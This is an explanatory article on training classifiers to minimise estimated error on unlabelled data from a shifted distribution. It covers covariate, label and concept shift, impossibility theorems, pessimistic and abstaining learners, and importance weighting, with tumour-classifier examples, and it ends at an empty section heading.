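# Training classifiers to minimise predicted error on unlabelled data from a shifted distribution

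## What does it mean to train on target examples whose labels are unknown?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam. Developers usually make one by supervised learning, in which they collect examples, have people attach the correct answer (the label) to each, and adjust the program until its answers match the labels. This works as long as later inputs resemble the examples. Often they do not, and often the only data available from the new setting are inputs without labels. One response is to estimate, without those labels, how often the classifier would be wrong in the new setting, and to train it to make that estimate small. Many methods do this, and they differ mainly in how they produce the estimate and in the assumptions under which it is correct.

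### A tumour classifier moves to a new hospital

In a typical case, described in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021), a classifier marks small patches of lymph-node tissue as tumour or normal. It learns from labelled slides from several hospitals and then has to work at a new hospital that supplied no labels. Hospitals differ in their patients and in their staining procedures, which change the colours of the images. Labelling requires painstaking work by expert pathologists, while unlabelled slides accumulate through routine hospital work. The test includes about 600,000 unlabelled patches from the new hospital alone. Plain supervised training reached 85.8% accuracy at the familiar hospitals and 70.8% at the new one.

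The familiar hospitals represent the *source distribution*, which the labelled training examples come from. The new hospital represents the *target distribution*, where the classifier will be used and only unlabelled examples are available. A distribution here means how often each combination of input and label occurs.

A *loss function* measures how bad each answer is, given the true label. The simplest one is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Kouw and Loog (2018) explain in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* that training rarely uses this function directly, because its value jumps between 0 and 1 and gives gradient-based methods no slope to follow. Training usually uses a smoother loss instead, such as the log loss, which grows as the classifier assigns less probability to the true label.

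The *risk* of a classifier is its average loss over a whole distribution. With a charge of 1 per mistake, the risk is simply the error rate. For a classifier $f_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, the risk on the target distribution $p_T$ is

$$R_T(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_T}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big],$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ its true label and $\ell$ the loss. Nobody can average over every slide a hospital might ever produce, so in practice people average over a sample. On the source side that is easy. On the target side the sample contains the $x$ of each pair and lacks the $y$, and the loss needs both.

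A *predicted target risk*, written $\hat R_T(\theta)$, is an estimate of $R_T(\theta)$ made without target labels. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) pose the task of estimating a fixed model's risk, given a loss function and unlabelled inputs from the test distribution. They then point out that one can also train a model by choosing $\theta$ to minimise this estimate.

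### How the target can differ from the source

Whether an estimate of this kind is any good depends on what changed between the hospitals. The probability of meeting an input $x$ together with a label $y$ factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

The usual names for shifts record which factor moved.

Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change in frequency, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Suppose the new hospital treats older patients, whose tissue looks different on average, but any particular image would mean the same thing in either place. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes an extreme case. A startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men used university students as its healthy group, because blood from healthy older men was hard to get. A classifier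 could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, none of which had anything to do with the disease. According to the chapter, conventional methods were unlikely to correct this.

Under *label shift*, the labels change in frequency, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. The new hospital might be a cancer centre, where tumours are more common but look as they do elsewhere. Medical papers often call this prevalence shift. It can also change the best guess for an individual image. Suppose a pattern appears in 30% of tumour patches and 10% of normal ones. If tumours make up a tenth of all patches, a patch with the pattern has a 25% chance of being tumour, so "normal" is the better guess. If they make up half, the chance rises to 75% and "tumour" is the better guess. A method that assumes covariate shift would keep the chance at 25% in both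 cases.

Under *concept shift*, the probability of each label given the input changes. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of health centres that use slightly different annotation policies or grading scales, so that the same scan gets a different label depending on where a doctor reads it. If the scans look the same as before, the unlabelled data show no sign of the change. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that more target inputs make estimates of the input frequencies more precise but don't reveal which labels go with the inputs, unless some assumption links target to source.

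It can be hard to tell which of these types of shift a real case involves. The standard example is a new scanner, which *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) classes as covariate shift. Castro and colleagues treat it separately as "acquisition shift", since a scanner changes how the same anatomy turns into an image. If the new machine renders everything darker, a dark region that used to suggest disease may now be healthy tissue. The chance of the label given the pixels has then changed, which covariate shift assumes does not happen. Unlabelled data may not show which type of shift has occurred. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a change in image characteristics can alter the spread of a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in how common the disease is. If a hospital's classifier suddenly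 reports more tumours, the cause could be a rise in tumours or a new stain. The simple recalibration that suits a rise in tumours assumes that only their prevalence has changed.

### The training objective

With labelled source examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ and a predicted target risk in hand, the general objective is

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\hat R_T(\theta).$$

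The first term is the average source loss, which fits the classifier to the known labels. The second is the predicted target risk, weighted by $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives *source-only training*, the baseline these methods have to beat. Choosing a good value above zero is hard because there are no labelled target data on which to measure accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues tuned such settings on labelled data from a third distribution, which works only to the extent that this distribution resembles the target.

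The second term has no single standard form. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that when true labels are unavailable, a method has to construct a surrogate that correlates with performance on the task. These surrogates fall into a few families.

- Reweighting counts a labelled source example more heavily the commoner its kind is in the target, so that a weighted average of known losses stands in for the unknown one.
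- Other methods take the classifier's own predictions on target inputs as if they were the truth and compute the loss from those; entropy minimisation, which trains the classifier to be more confident, belongs here.
- A third approach, that of Steinhardt and Liang, draws on parts of the input that give independent evidence about the label, and infers the error from how well they agree.
- Some methods begin with a proven limit on target error, such as the one Kouw and Loog set out, and shrink the part of it that measures how different source and target look.
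- Finally, one can train several rules that all fit the source labels and use their disagreements on target inputs, since at most one of two conflicting answers can be right.

Only some of these are strictly estimates of error. A measure of how different two piles of slides look plays the same part in the objective, but it does not count expected mistakes. Each family also relies on an assumption. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), which reviews current ways of estimating a deployed model's performance without fresh labels, describes a common assumption that only the inputs have shifted and the relation between input and label has not changed.

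### Which data a method has, and when

Unlabelled data enter training in several neighbouring fields, and results from one do not automatically carry over to another.

| Setting | Labelled data | Unlabelled data | When the unlabelled data come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised learning | A few examples, usually from the distribution of interest | Many more from the same distribution | During training |
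| Domain adaptation | Source examples | Target inputs | During training, alongside the source examples |
| Test-time adaptation | Source examples, during the original training only | Target inputs | After deployment, as the model makes its predictions |

In *semi-supervised learning*, a hospital might label 500 of its own slides and train on those plus half a million unlabelled ones from the same archive. Castro and colleagues explain why this might help. Similar images tend to share a label and form clusters, so unlabelled images can show where the sparse regions between clusters lie, which is where the boundary between classes should ideally run. They also warn that accuracy can suffer when the labelled and unlabelled sets contain different proportions of sick and healthy patients. This difference is a label shift, which semi-supervised learning was not designed to handle.

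In *domain adaptation*, the developer has labelled source slides and unlabelled target slides at the same time and trains on both, so the full objective above applies. In *test-time adaptation*, the model is already deployed. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) give practical reasons for this setting in *Tent*: a company may ship a model without its training data to protect privacy, save bandwidth or guard a commercial asset, and a user may lack the computing power to process that data again. Their method uses only the trained model and the incoming inputs. It drops the first term of the objective and minimises only the second, so the source labels affect the result only through the trained parameters that adaptation starts from.

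Source-free adaptation is one intermediate arrangement, in which the developer no longer has the source data but can train on the entire target set before the model makes its final predictions. Xiao and Snoek (2024) treat it as a separate category in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, and observe that the large majority of test-time methods address covariate shift.

### A hundred scans

A small example shows how the objective can fall while the errors stay where they are. Suppose a classifier with two possible answers, tumour and normal, reads 100 scans at the new hospital. It is 95% confident in its answer on 80 of them and 60% confident on the other 20. If those probabilities are honest, it should be wrong on 5% of the first group and 40% of the second:

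$$80 \times 0.05 + 20 \times 0.40 = 4 + 8 = 12 \text{ errors}.$$

Twelve errors in 100 is a predicted target risk of 12%, computed without labels. Suppose a pathologist then checked every scan and found 4 mistakes among the 80 and 14 among the 20, making the true risk 18%. The classifier's *calibration*, the agreement between its confidence and how often it is right, is perfect on the 80 and poor on the 20, where its confidence is 60% but only 30% of its predictions are correct.

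The classifier is next trained to lower the predicted number of errors, and the quickest way to do that is to raise its confidence. If its confidence on the 20 doubtful scans rises to 95% and no decision changes, the prediction drops to $100 \times 0.05 = 5$ errors. The true number is still 18, so the estimate, which was 6 errors too low before training, is now 13 too low.

Reversing the answer on each of the 20 scans would give a much better classifier, with 6 mistakes on those scans and 10 overall. But at 95% confidence this classifier would also have a predicted total of 5 mistakes, so the estimate does not distinguish between the two. Training also tends to keep the existing answers, because the most direct way to become certain from 60% confidence in an answer is to become more confident in that answer, whether or not it is right. The source term can prevent this only if the source data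 include scans similar enough to these 20 that the change would raise the loss on them.

The outcome depends on how many of the classifier's uncertain predictions are wrong. Had the classifier been right on most of the doubtful scans, training it to be more confident in its first guesses would have done little harm and might have corrected some of its mistakes. Wang and colleagues chose their objective because they found that more confident predictions on artificially corrupted images were more often correct.

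### Why safety researchers took an interest

Part of the early interest in estimating risk without labels came from work on AI accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed robustness to a changed distribution among five practical research problems. They were more concerned that a system would fail on unfamiliar inputs without any warning than that it would perform badly on them. Their examples include speech recognisers trained on clean recordings that fail on noisy ones while remaining highly confident, and a medical classifier that gives a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for human inspection. They wanted a model that often performs well on the new distribution and can detect when it is performing badly.

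For the second of these aims, they discuss estimating a model's risk from unlabelled test data, which they call "unsupervised risk estimation" and credit to earlier work from 2010. This might succeed even where prediction is hopeless, because if the new inputs look nothing like the old ones, the estimator only has to return a large number. They are wary of estimates that assume covariate shift, which they call a very strong and untestable assumption, because it may fail without any sign. They mention improving the model only as a further benefit, remarking that knowing its performance on a new distribution could make it possible to adapt to it.

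Those two uses can conflict. Suppose the hospital in the example sends every scan below 90% confidence to a radiologist. Before the extra training, the radiologist sees the 20 doubtful scans and could catch 14 of the 18 errors. Afterwards, all 100 scans clear the threshold, so the radiologist sees none of them.

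## What can unlabelled target data reveal about the classifier's error?

Without target labels, any estimate of the classifier's error requires an assumption that relates the labels to something observable. How much the unlabelled data can contribute depends heavily on that assumption.

### Two worlds with the same scans

Suppose the new hospital sends 100 unlabelled scans. Sixty look like scans from the familiar hospitals, and the classifier gets 3 of those wrong. The other 40 show a texture that never appeared in the source data. The classifier labels 30 of these as tumour and 10 as normal.

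The texture has two possible explanations. In world A it comes from a rare kind of tumour, so all 40 scans show tumours. In world B it comes from a harmless chemical used to prepare the slides, and all 40 are normal. The classifier makes 3 + 10 = 13 errors in world A and 3 + 30 = 33 in world B. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target scans are the same in both worlds, so a method that computes a predicted risk from them has to return the same number in both. If it returns 13%, it is 20 points too low in world B. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is 23%, which is off by 10 points in either world.

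Collecting more unlabelled scans would not help, because they would look the same in both worlds. The target risk is not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited observable data would not determine its value under the stated assumptions.

Training has the same problem, because a method given these data produces the same classifier in both worlds. That classifier mislabels in one world every unfamiliar scan it labels correctly in the other. If it learns to call all 40 tumour, it makes 3 errors in world A and 43 in world B. If it instead tosses a coin for each of the 40, it makes 23 errors on average in both worlds. The risk is then perfectly predictable, but only because the classifier ignores the content of those 40 scans.

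Assuming covariate shift does not determine which world is the real one, because the assumption allows any target label for an input that never occurs in the source.

### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned this kind of example into general results. Their setting is domain adaptation, and they judge the learner's output against the best rule in some fixed class, such as all rules that cut a line at one point. They examine three assumptions:

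- Covariate shift holds.
- The source and target inputs are close. For any two rules in the class, take the set of inputs on which they disagree. The source and the target must put nearly the same share of their inputs in every such set.
- One rule in the class does well on both distributions, so that $\lambda = \min_h\,[R_S(h) + R_T(h)]$ is small, where $R_S$ and $R_T$ are the source and target error rates.

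Earlier work had shown that a learner can do well on the target if the source and target inputs are close and some rule is good on both, even if the learner ignores the target inputs and simply fits the source labels. The 2010 theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either condition.

The construction behind the first of these failures fits in a few steps.

1. Mark 1,000 evenly spaced points on a line and number them.
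2. Let the source examples fall only on the odd-numbered points, all with label 0. Let the target inputs fall only on the even-numbered points.
3. Take as the class all threshold rules, which give label 1 below some cut and label 0 above it. Two such rules disagree only on the stretch between their cuts. Any stretch contains equal numbers of odd and even points, give or take one, so the source and target shares differ by at most 1 in 500. With more points the difference shrinks towards zero.
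4. In world A, give every even point the label 1. In world B, give every even point the label 0. No point occurs in both source and target, so covariate shift holds in both worlds.
5. The learner receives the same data in both worlds. Its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so in at least one of them it errs on half the target inputs or more.

The theorem applies to every learner and every sample size, as long as no target labels are available. For each learner, there is a labelling on which its error is at least one half with probability at least one half.

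Adding the third assumption, that a good joint rule exists, rules out world A and so amounts to assuming world B. In world B, the rule "always 0" makes no errors on either source or target. In world A, any threshold that classifies more of the target correctly misclassifies about that much more of the source, so $\lambda$ stays close to 1. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) points out that measuring $\lambda$ usually takes at least some labelled target data. With only unlabelled target data, a developer can check whether the inputs are close, but usually has to assume that $\lambda$ is small.

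The other theorem still assumes that some rule does well on both source and target, but drops the assumption that their inputs are distributed similarly. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 everywhere except between 0.97 and 0.99, where the label is 0, and all the target inputs lie above 0.99. The best threshold for the source predicts 1 below 0.97 and 0 above it, so it is wrong only on the top 1% of source inputs. If the target labels are 1, source-only training gets every target input wrong, while reweighting the source examples to match the target gets every one right. If the target labels are 0, these results are reversed. In both cases some threshold has a combined source and target error of 2% or less. To keep covariate shift true in both cases, the proof interleaves odd and even points above 0.99, as in the construction above.

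These examples keep the source and target inputs apart, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that giving every target point a tiny share of the source probability would not change the outcome. Covariate shift would then determine the target labels in principle, but a learner could discover them only with enough source data to include those rare points. There are so many possible images that the same one will rarely appear in both the source and target samples. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) later found that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. They also describe settings where most of those examples can be unlabelled target inputs, and the number of source labels needed returns to its ordinary level.

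Unlabelled target inputs can help even a learner that already knows every label, by showing which points it needs to classify correctly. Redko and colleagues present a theorem that rests on three points in a row, labelled 1, 0 and 1. A single straight boundary cannot separate the middle point from both outer ones, so a learner limited to such boundaries must misclassify at least one point. The target contains the middle point and only one of the outer points, in equal parts. A learner that knows which outer point the target contains can reach zero error, while one that guesses wrong may err on half the target. The source labels, however many there are, do not show which outer point is missing, but a handful of unlabelled target inputs does.

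### How much unlabelled data help without a shift

Unlabelled data has limited value even when the source and target distributions are the same. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) compares an ordinary learner with one that is given the exact distribution of the inputs, as if it had unlimited unlabelled examples.

Their simplest case is again a threshold on a line, now with a true cut that separates the labels without error. Labelled examples narrow the cut's position to the gap between the highest input labelled 1 and the lowest input labelled 0. An ordinary learner can place its cut at one end of this gap. A learner given the input distribution can place its cut so that half of the gap's inputs fall on each side, which halves the worst possible error. To be 95% sure of an error below 1%, the first learner needs at most about 300 labels and the second at most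 about 185. As the required certainty rises, the ratio of these two label counts approaches 2, and no method can reduce the number of labels by a much larger factor.

The shape of the distribution does not matter here, provided it is smooth. The paper argues that stretching the line in some places and squeezing it in others turns any smooth distribution into a uniform one, and a threshold is still a threshold afterwards. Even two clear clusters with a gap between them become uniform, so without some assumption about how labels relate to clusters, the clusters carry no information about where the threshold lies. The paper also conjectures that something similar holds for any class of rules. *The Pessimistic Limits and Possibilities of Margin-based Losses in Semi-supervised Learning* (Krijthe and Loog, 2018) reports that a slightly modified version of the conjecture is true for classes of limited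 complexity and false for richer ones, and credits both findings to *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013).

Putting the boundary in the sparse region between clusters can cause avoidable errors even when each label produces its own cluster. In one example from the 2008 paper, the two labels produce bell curves of equal width whose centres are two standard deviations apart, and the best boundary runs through the densest point of the combined data. In another, one bell curve is wider than the other, and a cut at the sparsest point makes about a quarter more mistakes than the best cut, or twice as many with a less natural pair of curves.

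### Which way the cause runs

Whether the inputs carry information about the labels may depend on which of the two causes the other. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) assume that the process turning a cause into its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs, so knowing one gives no information about the other.

Suppose first that the input causes the label. For example, a classifier uses a worker's exposure to a chemical to predict whether the worker will fall ill. Exposures cluster around 10 and 20 units because the factory has two kinds of job. The chemical might start to harm people at 8, 15 or 22 units, and we can't tell which from the clusters. More exposure records without health outcomes improve the estimate of $p(x)$, the frequency of each input, but not the estimate of $p(y\mid x)$, the chance of each label given the input.

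Now suppose that the label causes the input. Illness raises the level of some marker in the blood, and a classifier has to infer the illness from the marker. The frequency of each reading is

$$p(x) = \sum_y p(y)\,p(x\mid y),$$

a mixture of the readings that healthy people produce and those that sick people produce. If a thousand unlabelled readings form two humps, the humps probably correspond to the two groups. A few labelled patients show which hump is which, and the unlabelled readings then locate the centre and width of each hump far better than those few patients could. The same ingredients, $p(y)$ and $p(x\mid y)$, also determine $p(y\mid x)$, which is why knowledge of the inputs can carry over to the labels.

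Schölkopf and colleagues' example of the second kind is handwriting, where the intention to write a 7 causes the image of a 7. They say that they prove no theorems. Their evidence is a reanalysis of results from three earlier studies, and it fitted their hypothesis. The argument also assumes that no hidden factor influences both input and label. If older workers hold the high-exposure jobs and are frailer regardless of exposure, exposure clusters do carry information about illness. Even in the favourable direction, *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) concludes only that learning from unlabelled data is possible "in principle".

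The direction of cause also affects which shifts are plausible. If inputs cause labels, a change in the inputs gives no reason to expect a change in $p(y\mid x)$, so covariate shift is a natural assumption. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) holds that it should be expected only in this direction. Unfortunately for a developer, covariate shift is therefore easiest to believe in the problems where unlabelled inputs are least informative about the labels. Target inputs are still useful there, because a simple rule fitted to limited data may be accurate where source inputs are common and poor where target inputs are common, and the unlabelled data show where to improve the fit. If labels cause inputs, the developer must work out whether the shift is more like the earlier example's rise in tumours or its new stain before correcting for either.

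For many tasks, it is debatable whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. A tumour affects how tissue looks, but if the label is a pathologist's verdict on an image of the tissue, the image causes the label.

### Training against the worst possible labels

A developer who doubts all of these assumptions can try to prepare for the worst. Instead of guessing the missing labels, one can train the classifier to do as well as possible on the least favourable labels:

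$$\min_\theta\,\max_q\,R_T(\theta; q),$$

where $q$ stands for a way of labelling the target inputs. Without any restriction on $q$ this leads nowhere. The worst labelling simply contradicts every answer, and the best defence is to toss a coin. Useful versions either restrict the labellings or change what the classifier has to beat.

Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, restrict the labellings. They assume covariate shift and allow only those label patterns that reproduce certain averages measured on the source data, such as the average value of each feature among examples with a given label. For the log loss, the classifier that does best against the worst permitted pattern has the form

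$$\hat p(y\mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{p_S(x)}{p_T(x)}\;\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\right),$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of features and $p_S(x)/p_T(x)$ compares how common the input is in the source and the target. Suppose the features favour "tumour" over "normal" by a score of 3. If the input is equally common in both places, the classifier gives tumour a probability of 95%. If it is ten times rarer in the source, the score shrinks to 0.3 and the probability drops to 57%. For an input that never occurs in the source it is 50%.

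Entropy minimisation would do the opposite and make the classifier more confident on those same inputs. The method also predicts a worst-case risk. If the true labels are among the permitted patterns, the classifier's log loss on the target will on average be no higher than this prediction. Under a large shift, however, most target inputs are rare in the source, so the classifier is cautious and most of its predictions end up near 50%. The method also needs the ratio of input frequencies, which is hard to estimate for images.

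Loog (2016), in *Contrastive Pessimistic Likelihood Estimation for Semi-Supervised Classification*, keeps all labellings in play but changes the goal. The new classifier only has to do at least as well as the ordinary supervised one, whatever the missing labels turn out to be:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_q\,\big[L(\theta;q) - L(\theta_{\text{sup}};q)\big].$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the labelled and unlabelled data together, and $\theta_{\text{sup}}$ is the supervised solution. The result can never be above zero, because keeping $\theta_{\text{sup}}$ gives exactly zero. If it is below zero, the new classifier has lower loss than the supervised one under every possible labelling of the unlabelled data. Loog applied this to classifiers that model how each label produces its inputs, and showed that a strict improvement is essentially guaranteed for linear discriminant analysis, a classical method of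 this kind.

Many common classifiers do not allow such an improvement. Krijthe and Loog study linear classifiers with two labels, +1 and −1, which compute a score for each input and predict the sign of that score. The *margin* is the score multiplied by the true label, so it is positive when the prediction is right. In logistic regression and support vector machines, the loss never rises as the margin grows. They prove that, for any such loss, a method that uses unlabelled data and does better than supervised training under one labelling of that data must do worse under another.

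Suppose the supervised classifier gives an unlabelled input a score of 1 and a new classifier gives it a score of 2. With the logistic loss, this change reduces the loss from 0.31 to 0.13 if the true label is +1, but raises it from 1.31 to 2.13 if the true label is −1. Lowering the score would have the reverse effect. Every unlabelled input therefore has a label for which the new classifier's loss is no lower than the supervised classifier's. The new classifier also has a higher loss on the labelled data, because the supervised classifier minimises that loss. If every unlabelled input has the unfavourable label, the new classifier's total loss is therefore higher. The proof does not depend on where the unlabelled inputs came from, so it also applies when they come from a shifted target distribution.

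The squared loss, $(1 - \text{margin})^2$, is an exception because it also penalises scores that are too high. Suppose the supervised score is 3 and the new one is 2. The loss falls from 4 to 1 if the label is +1 and from 16 to 9 if the label is −1, so it falls whichever label is correct. A small move towards 2 adds almost nothing to the loss on the labelled data, because the supervised solution minimises that loss. Krijthe and Loog prove that a safe improvement exists whenever all the unlabelled inputs have scores above 1 or below −1. But lowering a score from 3 to 2 does not change the predicted label, so reducing the loss may not improve accuracy. Krijthe and Loog acknowledge this, and add that squared-loss classifiers often do well in practice and that pessimistic versions of them have also improved results.

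The negative result counts a method as unsafe if it does worse under even one possible labelling, however implausible. A method that cut the error by five points on 99 datasets out of 100 and raised it by one point on the last would fail this test, yet most developers would be glad to have it. Krijthe and Loog say that a weaker guarantee, of doing better in expectation, might be achievable. Singh et al. (2008), in *Unlabeled Data*, show that learning with unlabelled data significantly outperforms supervised learning on large classes of problems. This is compatible with the worst-case theorems, since an average is taken over some range of problems, and choosing that range is itself an assumption about how labels relate to inputs. A developer who expects many ordinary problems can reasonably rely on average performance, but doing so is harder to justify for a hospital with one scanner and one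 set of patients.

### Declining to answer

Another option is to let the classifier abstain. In the two-world example, it could answer the 60 familiar scans and pass the 40 unfamiliar ones to a radiologist. It would then make 3 errors in 60 answers (5%) in both worlds. Abstaining on the ambiguous inputs makes the risk on the remaining ones identifiable. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) studies learners that can abstain, and it lets the target inputs come from any distribution.

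A classifier can decide when to refuse by keeping every rule that fits the source labels and answering only where all those rules agree. Suppose the true rule is a threshold, the highest source input labelled 1 is at 40, and the lowest labelled 0 is at 60. Every threshold that fits these data gives label 1 up to 40 and label 0 from 60 upwards, so the classifier answers in those ranges and refuses in between. It makes no mistakes, wherever the target inputs lie, and its refusal rate can be calculated in advance from the unlabelled target data. The refusal rate matters because a classifier that refuses everything also makes no mistakes. If 70% of the target inputs fall between 40 and 60, the classifier still makes no mistakes but refuses too often to be of much use.

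A classifier that can refuse to answer still needs assumptions. In the construction with odd and even points, every odd point has label 0, so the thresholds that fit the source agree on almost every even point and predict 0. In world A, all those predictions are wrong because the true labels do not follow a threshold. Refusing inputs that look unfamiliar would not help either, because each even point is right next to odd ones.

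### Assumptions that identify the target risk

If the source and target input distributions are close and a single rule does well on both domains, the target risk is bounded above but not determined. Each assumption below would determine it, given enough data. Unlabelled data can sometimes show that one of these assumptions is false. Under label shift, for example, the target input distribution must be a mixture of the source input distributions for each label. If no mixture fits, the assumption is false, but a good fit does not prove it true.

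| Assumption | What then gives the target risk |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift, and every kind of target input also occurs in the source | Source losses, reweighted to match the target inputs |
| Label shift, every target label occurs in the source, and different label frequencies always produce different inputs | The label frequencies that best explain the target inputs |
| Three parts of the input are independent given the label, and each predicts it better than chance | How often predictions from the three parts agree |
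| The classifier is calibrated on the target | Its average stated chance of being wrong |
| Each cluster of target inputs has a single label, and source examples show which | A count of predictions that differ from their cluster's label |
| One rule from a known class labels both source and target, and all rules that fit the source agree on the target inputs | A comparison with the labels those rules agree on |

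## How can labelled source examples be reweighted to represent the target?

Under covariate shift, a developer can use the labelled source data to measure how often a classifier errs on each kind of input, but the mix of inputs differs from the target's. The developer can correct the mix by giving more weight to source examples whose inputs are relatively more common in the target, then train the classifier to minimise the weighted average loss. A similar correction works for label shift once the developer estimates how common each label is in the target.

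### Importance weights under covariate shift

Suppose 90% of the source slides come from younger patients and 10% from older ones, while the new hospital's slides are split evenly. In both places the classifier errs on 5% of slides from younger patients and 20% of slides from older ones, so its error rate is 6.5% on the source and 12.5% on the target. We can calculate the target error rate without target labels by giving each source slide from a younger patient a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each one from an older patient a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted error rate on the source slides is then 12.5%.

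The multiplier is the *importance weight*, $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, which measures how much more common an input is in the target than in the source. The general result follows in one line:

$$R_T(\theta) = \sum_{x,y} p_T(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y) = \sum_{x,y} p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,p(y\mid x)\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y) = \mathbb{E}_S\big[w(x)\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

The derivation assumes covariate shift, so the target risk uses the same $p(y\mid x)$ as the source. It then multiplies and divides by $p_S(x)$. With the correct weights, the weighted average loss over a source sample is an unbiased estimate of the target risk for any fixed classifier, meaning its errors average to zero over many samples. Because this estimate already uses the source labels, developers usually minimise it without adding a separate source term.

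Shimodaira (2000) proposed training on the weighted loss. According to *Stratified Learning* (Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues, 2021), he proved that with enough data the result approaches the model with the lowest target risk. He also found that weighting matters when the model is too simple to express the true relationship between input and label. For example, a straight line can't fit a curve everywhere, and the weights determine where it fits best.

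The derivation divides by $p_S(x)$, so every kind of target input must also occur in the source. In the earlier two-world example, even with correct weights, the reweighted error would include errors on the familiar scans but not on the scans with the new texture.

### Estimating the weights

Nobody knows the two input distributions exactly, so we have to estimate the weights from samples. We could estimate each density and divide the target's by the source's, but Chow notes in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) that this works poorly for high-dimensional inputs without strong assumptions about the shape of the densities. Other methods estimate the ratio directly. Kernel mean matching, for example, maps the inputs to a very rich feature space and chooses weights that bring the weighted source average close to the target average.

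A simple alternative is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, which requires no class labels. If the pooled data contain $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target inputs, Bayes' rule gives

$$w(x) = \frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{P(\text{target}\mid x)}{P(\text{source}\mid x)}.$$

With 1,000 inputs each from the source and the target, a source slide with an estimated 80% probability of coming from the target gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. At 98% the weight is 49, and at 99% it is 99. A one-point error in the probability can therefore about double an example's weight.

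This second classifier can also separate the two hospitals too well. If every slide from the new hospital carries some visual trace of its scanner, the classifier can tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, and nearly every source slide gets a weight close to zero. For the purpose of weighting, the two distributions then barely overlap, even though the trace may have no bearing on whether the tissue is cancerous.

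### The cost of uneven weights

Suppose 10 of 1,000 source examples have a weight of 50 and the other 990 have a weight of about 0.505. The weights add up to 1,000, their expected total, but the 10 heavy examples account for half of it. One extra mistake among them raises the estimated error rate by 5 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points without weights.

A common measure of this loss of precision is the *effective sample size*:

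$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{10\times 50^2 + 990\times 0.505^2} \approx \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{25{,}250} \approx 40.$$

The weighted estimate is roughly as noisy as an ordinary average over 40 examples.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, proved that the average squared weight governs how far a weighted estimate can stray. Suppose training chooses from a finite set $H$ of rules, using $n$ source examples and weights no larger than $M$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule in the set then satisfies

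$$R_T \le \hat R_w + \frac{2M\log(|H|/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]\,\log(|H|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\hat R_w$ is the weighted source loss. In the example, the average squared weight is about 25, so the last term is about five times as large as it would be without weights.

More source data does not always fix the problem. Cortes and colleagues consider bell-shaped inputs that have the same centre in the source and target but are ten times as spread out in the target. A source sample then contains a few points far from the centre, and the largest weight grows almost as fast as the sample size, so a handful of extreme points always dominates. In a two-dimensional simulation where the source clusters were 0.3 times as wide as the target clusters, weighted training still had an error rate near 50% after 5,000 examples. When they were 0.75 times as wide, the classifier learned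 fairly quickly. In theory, the boundary is at about 0.71, below which the average squared weight is infinite.

Capping the weights reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias. In the example, a cap of 10 raises the effective sample size from 40 to about 290, but the 10 heavy examples then carry a sixth of the total weight when they should carry half. If the classifier errs on 30% of inputs like those 10 and on 5% of the rest, its true target risk is 17.5%, but the capped and rescaled estimate is about 9%.

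Autenrieth and colleagues sort source and target inputs into five groups by their estimated probability of belonging to the source, then train a separate model in each group instead of weighting examples individually. Within a group, source and target inputs have nearly the same distribution, and an error in one estimated probability matters only if it moves the input to a different group. This gave the best published result on a benchmark for classifying supernovae by their changing brightness, where the labelled examples are unusually bright. When a group made up mostly of target inputs has too few source examples to train on, the method also uses examples from neighbouring groups, which brings back some bias.

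### Large networks can ignore the weights

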